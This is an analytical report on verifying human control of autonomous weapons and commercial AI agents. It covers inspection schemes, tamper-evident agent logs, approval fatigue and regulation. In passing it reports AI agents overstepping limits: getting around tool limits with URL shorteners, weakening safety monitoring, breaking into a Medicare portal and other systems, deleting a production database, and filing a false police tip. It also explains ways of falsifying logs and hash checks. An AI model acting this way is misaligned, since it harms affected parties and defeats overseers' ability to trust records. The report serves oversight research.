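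Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Lack of time does not seem to fully explain it in B.'s account, because three dozen approvals at 20 seconds each take only 12 minutes. Fortune (2024) reports that other officers blamed the length of the list and the low rank of most people on it. They also said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there, and checking for a male voice would have removed only the women among them.

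These claims come from unnamed sources, and Fortune could not verify them. The Israeli military, however, says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence source who called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts agree that software gathered data for analysts but conflict over how much checking took place before a target went to the strike team.

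The 20 seconds passed in an intelligence office, perhaps long before anyone flew an aircraft. A glass box at the pilot's station would have recorded a pilot carefully hitting the right building, but not the hasty decision.

American officers also used AI to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines data from many sources and marks possible targets in video with a yellow box. The user can then select a target and compare the weapons available to attack it. CSIS estimated that the United States was striking 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks into the campaign (Al-Monitor, 2026). RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

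The pace alone does not prove that officers rushed their reviews. Reviewing 500 targets for ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, which eleven officers could complete in one eight-hour shift. Outsiders do not know how many officers reviewed targets or how long they took. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target. It also quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who warns that people may rely too much on the system.

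If reviewers did approve whatever Maven suggested, their decisions would be no better than the software's. Tech Brew reported that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The system may have improved a good deal since, but the gap shows that careless approval could let through errors a human analyst would have caught.

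### Measuring judgement from a record

Records are better at exposing careless approval than at proving careful approval. If an operator fired two seconds after a target appeared on the screen, the operator did not weigh the risk to civilians, unless they had studied the target beforehand. But a two-minute delay does not prove that the operator spent the time weighing that risk. A treaty could set a minimum delay before firing, but a state could comply by simply telling its operators to wait, and a fixed minimum would be dangerous when a tank is about to fire at them.

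Approval rates could be more informative. An officer who accepted all of a thousand suggestions probably didn't examine them closely, although the suggestions might have been excellent. But the glass boxes make a record only when somebody orders an attack, so the treaty body would also need records of refusals to calculate an approval rate. Armed forces could also test judgement directly, though only under exercise conditions, by slipping false targets into the queue and counting how many the reviewers caught.

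Gubrud and Altmann saw that a button press was not enough. Under their standard, commanders must hold fire unless they have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A pilot watching live video could meet this standard. An officer clicking on Maven's yellow boxes probably could not, so the standard would forbid much of what the American military now does legally with a human in the loop. States that depend on such systems are unlikely to accept it.

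Many experts would also place the human decision earlier. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that people should exercise judgement when they have full information and no time pressure, rather than in the seconds of a machine-speed engagement. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three kinds of human control: limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration; measures to keep civilians out of the area; and supervision during the attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise judgement before deploying a weapon, which could leave room for autonomous weapons, but argues that the process must include some minimum of human agency.

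If a treaty accepted judgement made in advance, the treaty body would need the planning documents, the limits the commander set and the information available at the time, rather than a video of the operator's hands in the last half-minute. A state could hash and time-stamp these records in the same way, which would at least stop it from inventing a careful plan after a strike had gone wrong. But they would reveal far more than the video about how the state fights.

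### Random requests and delayed answers

The main proposed safeguard against false records is that the treaty body could request any of them. Altmann proposes that it select some attacks at random and others on challenge, when there are doubts about a particular event. Gubrud similarly suggests a quota of routine random inspections.

Random requests work well against edited records. Suppose a state has made 2,000 attacks and later altered the records of 40. If the treaty body requests 100 records at random, it has about an 87% chance of getting at least one altered record, which will always fail the hash check. This is much more reliable than inspecting drones for hidden software, where an inspector may examine the software that breaks the ban and not recognize it. But random requests don't help if the state staged the scenes, because those false records have valid hashes. They also can't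 find unrecorded attacks, since the treaty body draws its sample from the codes it has received.

Challenges are a way to deal with unrecorded attacks, and they depend on somebody noticing something odd, such as a reaction at machine speed or a captured drone with no control link. These signs only have to justify a request for the record, even if they don't prove a violation. The state must then produce a record whose hash the treaty body already holds. An innocent state could clear itself this way, which it cannot do today.

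Altmann would delay the requests until the information no longer affected the fighting, probably by some months and not much more than a year. This largely addresses the concern that inspections help the enemy. But a state could use autonomous weapons throughout a short war and face questions only afterwards, so in such a war the scheme would fail Nitze's test of timely detection. It might still deter a government that cared about its reputation or expected the other side to retaliate in kind.

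Gubrud and Altmann similarly limit their claim. They consider their proposed measures together, including inspections and investigations, sufficient for autonomous weapons that target people and "nonstrategic" military targets. For weapons that could upset the balance between major powers, they say states may need stronger measures.

### Little built since 2013

In 2024 Altmann still described the scheme as a concept that needed research, development and testing. He wanted computer scientists to build the glass boxes and try them in simulations, to work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and to study systematically how a state might cheat. States would later cooperate in tests on real hardware, modelled on the joint exercises governments have held for nuclear disarmament. No public prototype for a weapon seems to have followed.

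The closest working technology is a civilian prototype called Countersign, described in *I-HITL* (2026). It lets an online service check that a human approved an AI agent's action. The person approves the action by pressing a button or scanning a fingerprint on a phone or a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptographic keys. The paper also proves that no such guarantee is possible if the only parties are the human, the agent's platform and the service. A trusted device outside the agent's control is also needed, and it must be able to certify the keys it generates.

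The result supports using Gubrud and Altmann's separate keys and boxes rather than a control station that only reports what its operator did. But Countersign protects an honest person from a dishonest agent. Under a weapons treaty, a state that wants to cheat may control the person, the key and the station, and it can order a soldier to press a button.

Governments have shown little interest in making records for outsiders. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the expert group's final text dropped the July draft's references to traceability, predictability, reliability and explainability, after Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The final text kept the principle that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring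 constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme assumes a rule that a human decides on each attack, which the final text does not contain.

The mandate for the next two years of talks does not promise a duty to keep records. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed from the mandate in the last hours of the Review Conference. The talks still run by consensus, so any state could block such a duty.

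States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they might record attacks voluntarily to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. An army might also want such records to investigate its own mistakes. But national rules on human oversight can have gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's rules for buying software against an imaginary AI targeting programme. The programme's manager would have to follow the department's policy on responsible AI, but the software-buying rules contain no fixed mechanism for verifying, before development begins in earnest, that the system technically enables meaningful human oversight.

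## Can activity logs show what an AI agent did and who approved it?

Some cars already carry a device that records whether a person or a machine was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires one in every car with a system that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in a motorway lane. The recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a controlled stop because the driver has not responded, or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has the date, the time to the second and, where it matters, the reason, so an investigator can tell whether the driver switched the system off with a button or by turning the steering wheel. The recorder also logs abandoned lane changes, according to UN working party minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

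Doherty (2021), who co-chaired the UN group that worked on vehicle data recorders, described their purpose in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* as establishing the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. According to the minutes, the data may also help settle liability, but that is not the main aim. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what the next generation of recorders should store. Diplomats have since moved the guidance into annexes of a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

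The car recorder can easily show whether the driver or the automated system was in control, because control switches only a few times on a journey and one manufacturer builds the whole system. It provides little evidence of how closely a driver in control was watching the road. A commercial AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, some with a person's approval and some without, through software from several companies. Its log has to be much more detailed to show who was in control of each action.

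### What an agent's log would contain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a prototype that logs each action as one entry with eight fields. The right-hand column below fills in these fields for an invented case in which a shopping agent buys a laptop.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs that the model proposed | Pay the shop €880 |
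| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the action, and the result | Payments over €100 need approval |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the text of the prompt they saw | The customer, at 19:06:52 |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The payment request |
| Effects | What changed or came back | An order number |
| Context provenance | The sources that the agent had consulted | The shop's product page |
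| Code provenance | Versions of the agent software and its tools | A hash of each program |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

Intent and execution are separate fields because the agent software may run something other than what the model proposed. The approval field should contain a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since anyone with access to the log could type in a name. The design records actions, so the operator (the company that runs the agent) would also need to keep the customer's original instructions and the model's replies, in case the customer denied asking for a laptop.

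Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because some providers may forbid customers to log it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the omission may matter less over time.

Even a detailed log entry can be misleading. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A log that stored only the address the agent requested would show the shortening service, not the site the agent reached. The "effects" field might show the real destination, but only if the tool reported it.

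### How a chain of hashes exposes a deletion

An operator could hide a violation by deleting the log entry that records it. To expose deletions, the recorder puts a hash of each entry into the next one. If the operator deletes entry 412, the hash in entry 413 won't match entry 411, which now comes before it.

This stops careless cheating, but a determined operator that holds the whole log can delete entry 412 and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log for agents' permissions, acknowledges that only a copy of a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

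The flight recorder therefore sends a code to the outside world after every batch of, say, 100 entries. It first combines the hashes of the entries in batch t into a single code, Mₜ. It then combines this with the code for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and ∥ joins the two codes end to end. Only Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, leaves the operator's systems. Because each R depends on the one before, the operator can't remove a whole batch without breaking the sequence. The operator can also prove that one entry belongs to a batch without showing the other 99, because an auditor needs only that entry and about seven other hashes to recompute Mₜ.

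Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The simple chain missed an edit or deletion only when it affected the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. The batch codes caught those changes too. An operator could also keep two complete versions of the log and show different ones to different people. The test detected this only when the operator had published the codes.

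The full flight recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls overnight, that adds up to about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that another design took 93 times as long as adding entries to an ordinary list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. Most of the flight recorder's test data were synthetic, and the five real coding runs contained only 38 actions, none of them an approval. Even a tenfold error in the timings would hardly matter, though, because a single call to a model usually takes far longer than either recorder takes to log an action.

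The prototype publishes its codes on a blockchain. The researchers estimate that publishing codes for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A regulator could avoid this cost by collecting the codes itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral party, and under a national ban the law could name that party.

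None of this guarantees that the log is complete. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for the action and the hash checks still pass. An attacker who takes over the machine can also write false entries from then on. The agent might interfere with the recording too. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the recorder and its keys on a different machine from the agent, as *aiAuthZ* does.

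### Records that the operator does not hold

A commercial agent does most of its consequential work on systems run by other organizations, which keep records for their own purposes. Shops record sales, banks record payments, and airlines record passengers. If an operator deletes its own entry for a purchase, the shop's order and the bank's payment record remain, and the operator can't edit them. A state that launches an unrecorded drone strike faces no such routine check, because the people it attacks don't usually hold a matching, time-stamped record of who gave the order.

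Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a laptop but to get approval before paying. A week later, the customer finds a payment of €1,240 on their bank statement and complains that they had approved only €880. Here are five possible explanations and what each party's records would contain in each case.

| What happened | Agent operator's log | Shop's records | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer approved €1,240 and forgot | Approval and order for €1,240 | Order for €1,240 | Payment of €1,240 |
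| The agent ordered a dearer model | Approval for €880, order for €1,240 | Order for €1,240 | Payment of €1,240 |
| The same, but the operator then rewrote the approval | Approval and order for €1,240 | Order for €1,240 | Payment of €1,240 |
| The shop changed the price | Approval and order for €880 | Order for €1,240 | Payment of €1,240 |
| The operator deleted its entries | Nothing | Order for €1,240 | Payment of €1,240 |

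The deletion is easy to notice, because two outsiders have records of a purchase that the operator's log lacks. But the customer might have bought the laptop themselves and blamed the agent, in which case the operator's log would lack the purchase even though nobody had deleted anything. The shop may not be able to tell the difference, since few agents identify themselves reliably. If the agent is hosted, the company that provides its model has a fourth set of records and could check whether the agent was making model calls for this customer at 19:06.

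When the shop changes the price, the operator's log and the shop's records contradict each other. The bank can't settle which is right because it knows only what the shop charged, but the order confirmation might. If the shop's website sent the agent a page confirming €880, the log should contain that page or its hash, and the shop would have to explain the difference.

The rewritten approval is the hardest case for an investigator, because all three sets of records look the same as they would if the customer had forgotten what they approved. The shop and the bank know what the agent did, but only the customer and the operator saw the approval. An investigator could detect the change only if someone other than the operator held a hash of the original record. The outcome would be different if the bank had asked the customer to confirm the €1,240 payment in the bank's app, or if the customer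 had signed a purchase authority with a spending limit.

Third-party records are therefore strong evidence of what an agent did, but usually weak evidence of who approved it. Verifying a ban on unattended agents requires evidence of both, so it would have to combine the shop's and bank's records with a log that the operator can't secretly rewrite.

A regulator could also use outside records to look for violations that nobody has complained about. Suppose an operator's agents placed 10,000 orders with a shop, and the operator removed 100 of them from its log. If the regulator picks 300 orders at random from the shop's list and looks for each in the operator's log, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The regulator could not find such gaps through random requests under the glass-box scheme for weapons.

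This works only if the shop knows which orders came from the operator's agents, so a ban might have to require agents to identify themselves. Clocks and order numbers also have to match well enough to pair the records. This is much easier than matching an explosion to a drone, because a purchase leaves an amount, an account and a delivery address as well as a time.

Some of an agent's most harmful actions involve no outside party. In 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a log has to show which command ran, which safety rule checked it and whether a person approved it. When an agent deletes files or changes a spreadsheet on its owner's machines, the owner and the operator may hold the only records.

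### Eighty-three days in Australia, eighty-one in Philadelphia

A complete log has little value if nobody reads it in time. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

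- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff found it in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

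OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records and another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. The agency may have had evidence too, because the agent had created a small test file on the agency's server and read it back. Yet the documents suggest that the agency began investigating only because of OpenAI's email.

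There was a similar delay after a much less serious act by an Anthropic model. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then. They searched the site's records, found the tip, and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

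The Philadelphia case is good evidence that independent records are useful, but it also shows that they achieve little by themselves. The police could check Anthropic's account against a record that Anthropic didn't control. But anyone who looked only at the website would have seen another junk message, and only Anthropic knew that an AI model had written it.

A company can miss violations even when it is searching for them. In July 2026, after a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident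 from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as severe.

Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work. A regulator would face the same problem and would probably also need an AI model to do most of the reading, though it might not want one made by the company under investigation. Well-structured logs would help. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the dedicated field in their own log returned only the relevant entry.

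Both companies had full access to these transcripts and an obvious reason to search them. A regulator that receives only hashes would do worse, because it could use a hash to confirm a suspicion about an entry but not to find a suspicious entry. A ban that relied on logs would need to require someone to search them by a deadline.

### What 97 approvals in 100 are worth

A record of an approval, like a record of an order to fire, does not prove that the person thought about it. Commercial agents provide better data on this than weapons do, because their makers can count how often users click to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve too many actions stop paying close attention.

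Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic tested for carelessness more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt partway through each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful over time, with their rejection rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

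These results imply that a record of approval is very weak evidence that an action was safe. Suppose 1% of the commands an agent proposes are dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the harmless ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.9% of the approved commands would then be dangerous, slightly less than the 1% before review. If users rejected only 5% of the dangerous commands, as in a long session, the figure would be 0.98%.

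Anthropic published the study to promote auto mode, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but auto mode did better in both comparisons.

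People review plans more critically than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, since a developer may want a different design, but the high rate suggests that users at least read the plans. This is a reason for a law to require approval of plans and a few consequential actions instead of every step. However, the agent may depart from the plan, as in the laptop purchase, so the log would have to let an auditor compare the approved plan with what the agent did.

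The user may also have given an approval long before the action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed certain commands. On an overlapping measure, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. A log that recorded every such action as "approved by the user" would be technically accurate but useless for enforcing a ban. The log needs to show whether the user approved the action with a click or a standing rule allowed it, as the records available to Claude Code's administrators already do.

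An auditor could repeat the dangerous-command test on a company's own staff. Testing officers with false targets requires an exercise, but a software company can insert a fake prompt into an ordinary working day without running the command. The result would show whether the company's approval process catches dangerous commands, but it would not be evidence about any particular approval.

### What the law requires

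Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

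Even then, the duties will not cover many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that buys laptops or writes code for an online shop usually would not. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out. It also does not generally require a record of who approved an action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

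Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, and by then a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the ones from January.

The same July regulation lets officials from the EU's AI Office enter business premises, copy and seal records, and order a company to preserve data or give them access to its systems. A company that refuses could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers apply to the systems that the office supervises directly, which include many whose maker also built the underlying model. No proposal for an autonomous weapons treaty would give inspectors comparable power over an army.

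American states have focused on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation.

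OpenAI took 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the Medicare breach, which is longer than both deadlines allow, but the deadlines probably would not have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a false tip in a spam folder is very far from that. The reports also go to state authorities, not to the owner of the website an agent has broken into.

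If the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that does not search its logs may never face a deadline. A ban on unattended agents would therefore have to require log reviews at set intervals as well as a reporting deadline. It would also need a lower threshold for reporting, since running an agent without approval would be a violation even if it harmed nobody.

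### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object to giving a regulator logs that may contain business secrets, passwords and messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

Encryption deals with part of the objection. The flight recorder can encrypt the contents of each entry with a different key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that the decrypted entries match the published codes, but cannot read the other 997. However, the operator also holds a key for each batch, and if a court orders it to hand that over, the recipient can read every entry in the batch. Tool names and times also remain unencrypted, and a competitor could learn something from a list showing that a company's agents had queried a patent database every night for a month.

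*aiAuthZ* proposes a way to meet the demand that companies delete personal data. After a set period, the operator makes the encrypted contents of an entry unrecoverable but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision. An auditor can still confirm that nobody has removed an entry and that the system allowed a particular payment. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy European data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who describe a similar technique, say it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data and whether anyone could link what remains to a person.

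The technique also limits the time for settling disputes. Once the operator has erased the contents, the log might still prove that somebody approved a payment at 19:06:52, but not whether the prompt showed €880 or €1,240. The operator would have to keep the contents for longer than customers and regulators have to raise a complaint.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than military secrets are in the weapons talks, because a regulator doesn't compete with the company and the law can limit how it uses the company's records. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. The company still risks a leak, or a rival obtaining the records through a lawsuit. It could reduce both risks by storing the contents itself and giving the regulator only hashes until a specific suspicion arises, but the regulator would then have to rely on the company to search routinely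 for violations.

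## Can software be held to the version that was inspected?

Logs record what an agent has already done, and an inspection of a drone may be out of date within hours. A verifier could do better by approving one version of the software and then detecting any change to it. Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposals are probably the most detailed of this kind for weapons. Some would narrow inspections enough for armies to accept them, and others would let a verifier check later that the inspected software was still in place. Mittelsteadt offered them as a starting point for engineers, and no army seems to have adopted them.

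### Following commands back from the trigger

A drone consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, targeting, fuel management and weapons release. Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors need to open only the "verification zones", the subsystems that carry out decisions reserved for people. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need all of a weapon's code, because any unread part might contain a program that secretly controlled the rest. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, the owner can keep everything outside the verification zones closed, including the operating system, in "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that an AI is running in every quarantine zone unless someone shows otherwise.

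For a drone that drops bombs, an inspection would have four steps:

1. The state and the treaty body agree in advance that the weapons-release subsystem is a verification zone.
2. Inspectors read its code and check that it contains no AI.
3. They trace every channel through which it can receive instructions.
4. If any channel leads to a quarantine zone, the drone fails, because an AI could be sending the instructions. If all of them lead to open zones under human control, it passes.

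This only works if the zones are separate. Engineers could leave out any wiring between them, or put a "verification checkpoint" in front of the release subsystem. This program rejects instructions from unauthorised sources and could be short enough for an inspector to understand completely. One variant, the "centaur checkpoint", lets a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the order to fire.

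A drone with a centaur checkpoint would need a person's order for each attack, so it would not be an autonomous weapon. But software could still choose all the targets, and the person giving the order might check each one as briefly as the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name.

The tracing also has a gap that Mittelsteadt does not discuss. On a remotely operated drone, the order to fire arrives by radio, so an inspector who follows the wiring back from the bomb release reaches only the receiver. Software at the control station could send the same signal as a person pressing a button. Inspectors would have to examine the station too, or rely on something like the separate keys and glass boxes that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

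Mittelsteadt lists several weaknesses. Existing weapons were not designed this way, and their subsystems may be too interconnected to separate. A checkpoint could slow the weapon down, and opening any part of it could help hackers. States would also have to trust the design and want the agreement. Mittelsteadt compares the redesign to the work required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The United States did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023. That timescale suits large aircraft that serve for decades. Makers of small drones change their designs much more often, which would make checkpoints easier to introduce but give inspectors new designs to learn.

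### Checking for AI chips

Inspectors could also check the circuit boards without looking at the code. If the release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to a subsystem that might have one, an AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt thinks states would find this less intrusive, since an inspector can't easily steal a design by looking at a chip.

In 2021 Mittelsteadt expected the check to become more reliable, citing a McKinsey estimate that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI. But Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run their target-recognition model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Mittelsteadt had warned that ordinary processors, though slower at running AI, may be fast enough for a small drone. The check is better suited to large,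 expensive aircraft that have to process a lot of data quickly. Even there, inspectors would need an agreed list of features for recognising an AI chip. Mittelsteadt recommends the check as a first pass, to decide which weapons need a closer look.

### Detecting changes

After a successful inspection, the inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with the hash of the installed code on later visits. The state would not have to leave a copy of its design with them.

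Hashing would make random sampling far more effective. In the earlier example of a state that had secretly converted 50 of its 500 drones, inspectors who examined 40 had about an 8% chance of catching it, because they usually failed to recognise the forbidden software. If they compared hashes, they would only have to notice that the file had changed, and the chance would rise to about 99%.

A state could still reload the approved version before each visit. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests a device inside the weapon that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer. The device is theoretical, and Mittelsteadt admits that it would be somewhat invasive. An army would probably object to a drone that transmits signals for foreign inspectors, although the drone could store the hashes and send them after the mission.

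Mittelsteadt discusses the risk that someone could break the hash function and write altered code that produces the original hash, but considers this extremely unlikely because it might take decades of computing. Interfering with the measurement would be easier. If the drone's own computer calculates the hash, altered software can keep an untouched copy of the approved code and hash that instead. To prevent this, inspectors would have to read the memory chips directly or use separate hardware that the drone's software cannot control.

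Inspectors could instead keep a scrambled copy of the program and later compare it with the installed version. The copy would run exactly like the original, but people couldn't read it. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best scrambling techniques of the time took about a day to crack. Even if the scrambling were perfect, whoever held the copy could run it to find out what the weapon can do and look for weaknesses. Mittelsteadt judges this method less secure than hashing.

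The last proposal requires no access to the code. Computers emit weak electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, that vary with the instructions they process. Inspectors would fix a sensor to an approved drone, record the patterns its normal software produces, and have the sensor report any unfamiliar ones. The signals are too garbled to reveal what a program does. Mittelsteadt considers this an advantage because the sensor could detect a change without exposing secrets. DARPA-funded researchers used nearly the same method to detect malicious software and succeeded more than 99% of the time.

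Mittelsteadt warns that a chip's emissions change as it wears out, that radar, power lines and jamming equipment can interfere, and that a neural network's emissions may vary with the data it processes. Jamming is common where armies use drones, so false alarms might be too. The 99% figure does not measure false alarms. If a sensor wrongly flagged 1% of drones each day, a fleet of 500 would produce about five false alarms. The sensor also detects code only while it is running, so it would miss an autonomous mode that a state had installed but was saving for a major war.

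### Depositing a copy

Code escrow means depositing a copy of software with a trusted third party, to be opened or compared under agreed conditions. Companies use it so that if a supplier goes bankrupt, the third party releases the source code and the customer can maintain the program. Under a weapons treaty, inspectors could compare the deposited copy with the software on drones in service. After a suspicious attack, investigators could also read the copy to find out whether the drone could have chosen its own target, which they could not learn from a hash alone.

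The idea is undeveloped. Nobody seems to have published a worked-out weapons treaty based on code escrow, and Mittelsteadt's suggestion that inspectors keep a scrambled copy is about the closest thing to one. A treaty that relied on escrow would need at least four steps:

1. **Deposit.** The state hands over the source code, the trained weights of any neural networks, and the tools and instructions for turning the source code into the installed program.
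2. **Reproducible build.** The depository follows the instructions and obtains a program identical, bit for bit, to the one the state says it installs.
3. **Hash of the installed copy.** Inspectors choose drones at random and check that the software on each has the same hash.
4. **Trusted reader.** An expert reads the source code, either before approval or after an incident, to see whether an attack can start without a human command.

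The deposit may be incomplete. A drone can contain several computers, and a state might deposit the flight controller's code but leave out the guidance module's. A supplier may also have delivered some of the software without its source code, in which case the army has no readable version of that software to deposit.

Two builds of the same source code can have different hashes even when the state is honest, because the tools that turn the code into a program often insert the date or a file's location. Programmers can remove these differences, and some open-source projects already do. A dishonest state could tamper with the tools. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a modified compiler could add a back door to a program whose source code looked clean. Training a neural network again rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the depository would need the finished weights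 as well as the training program.

Step 3 has the weaknesses of any hash check. Inspectors need a way to read the drone's memory without its software falsifying the result, and they need to find every computer on board.

The hardest political problem is deciding who reads the code. An expert from a rival state would learn how the weapon works, while a neutral expert might not understand it well enough. A depository holding many countries' weapons code would also be an obvious target for spies. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information. States will probably accept more transparency for AI systems they consider more dangerous, according to the same paper.

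A treaty could reduce this risk by allowing each state to keep its own copy of the code and deposit only the hash. If investigators later had good reason to suspect an attack, the state would have to produce the code that matched the hash. It could refuse, but it could not substitute a cleaner version. Because inspectors would not read the code in advance, this arrangement would suit a rule on the use of autonomous weapons better than a ban on possessing them.

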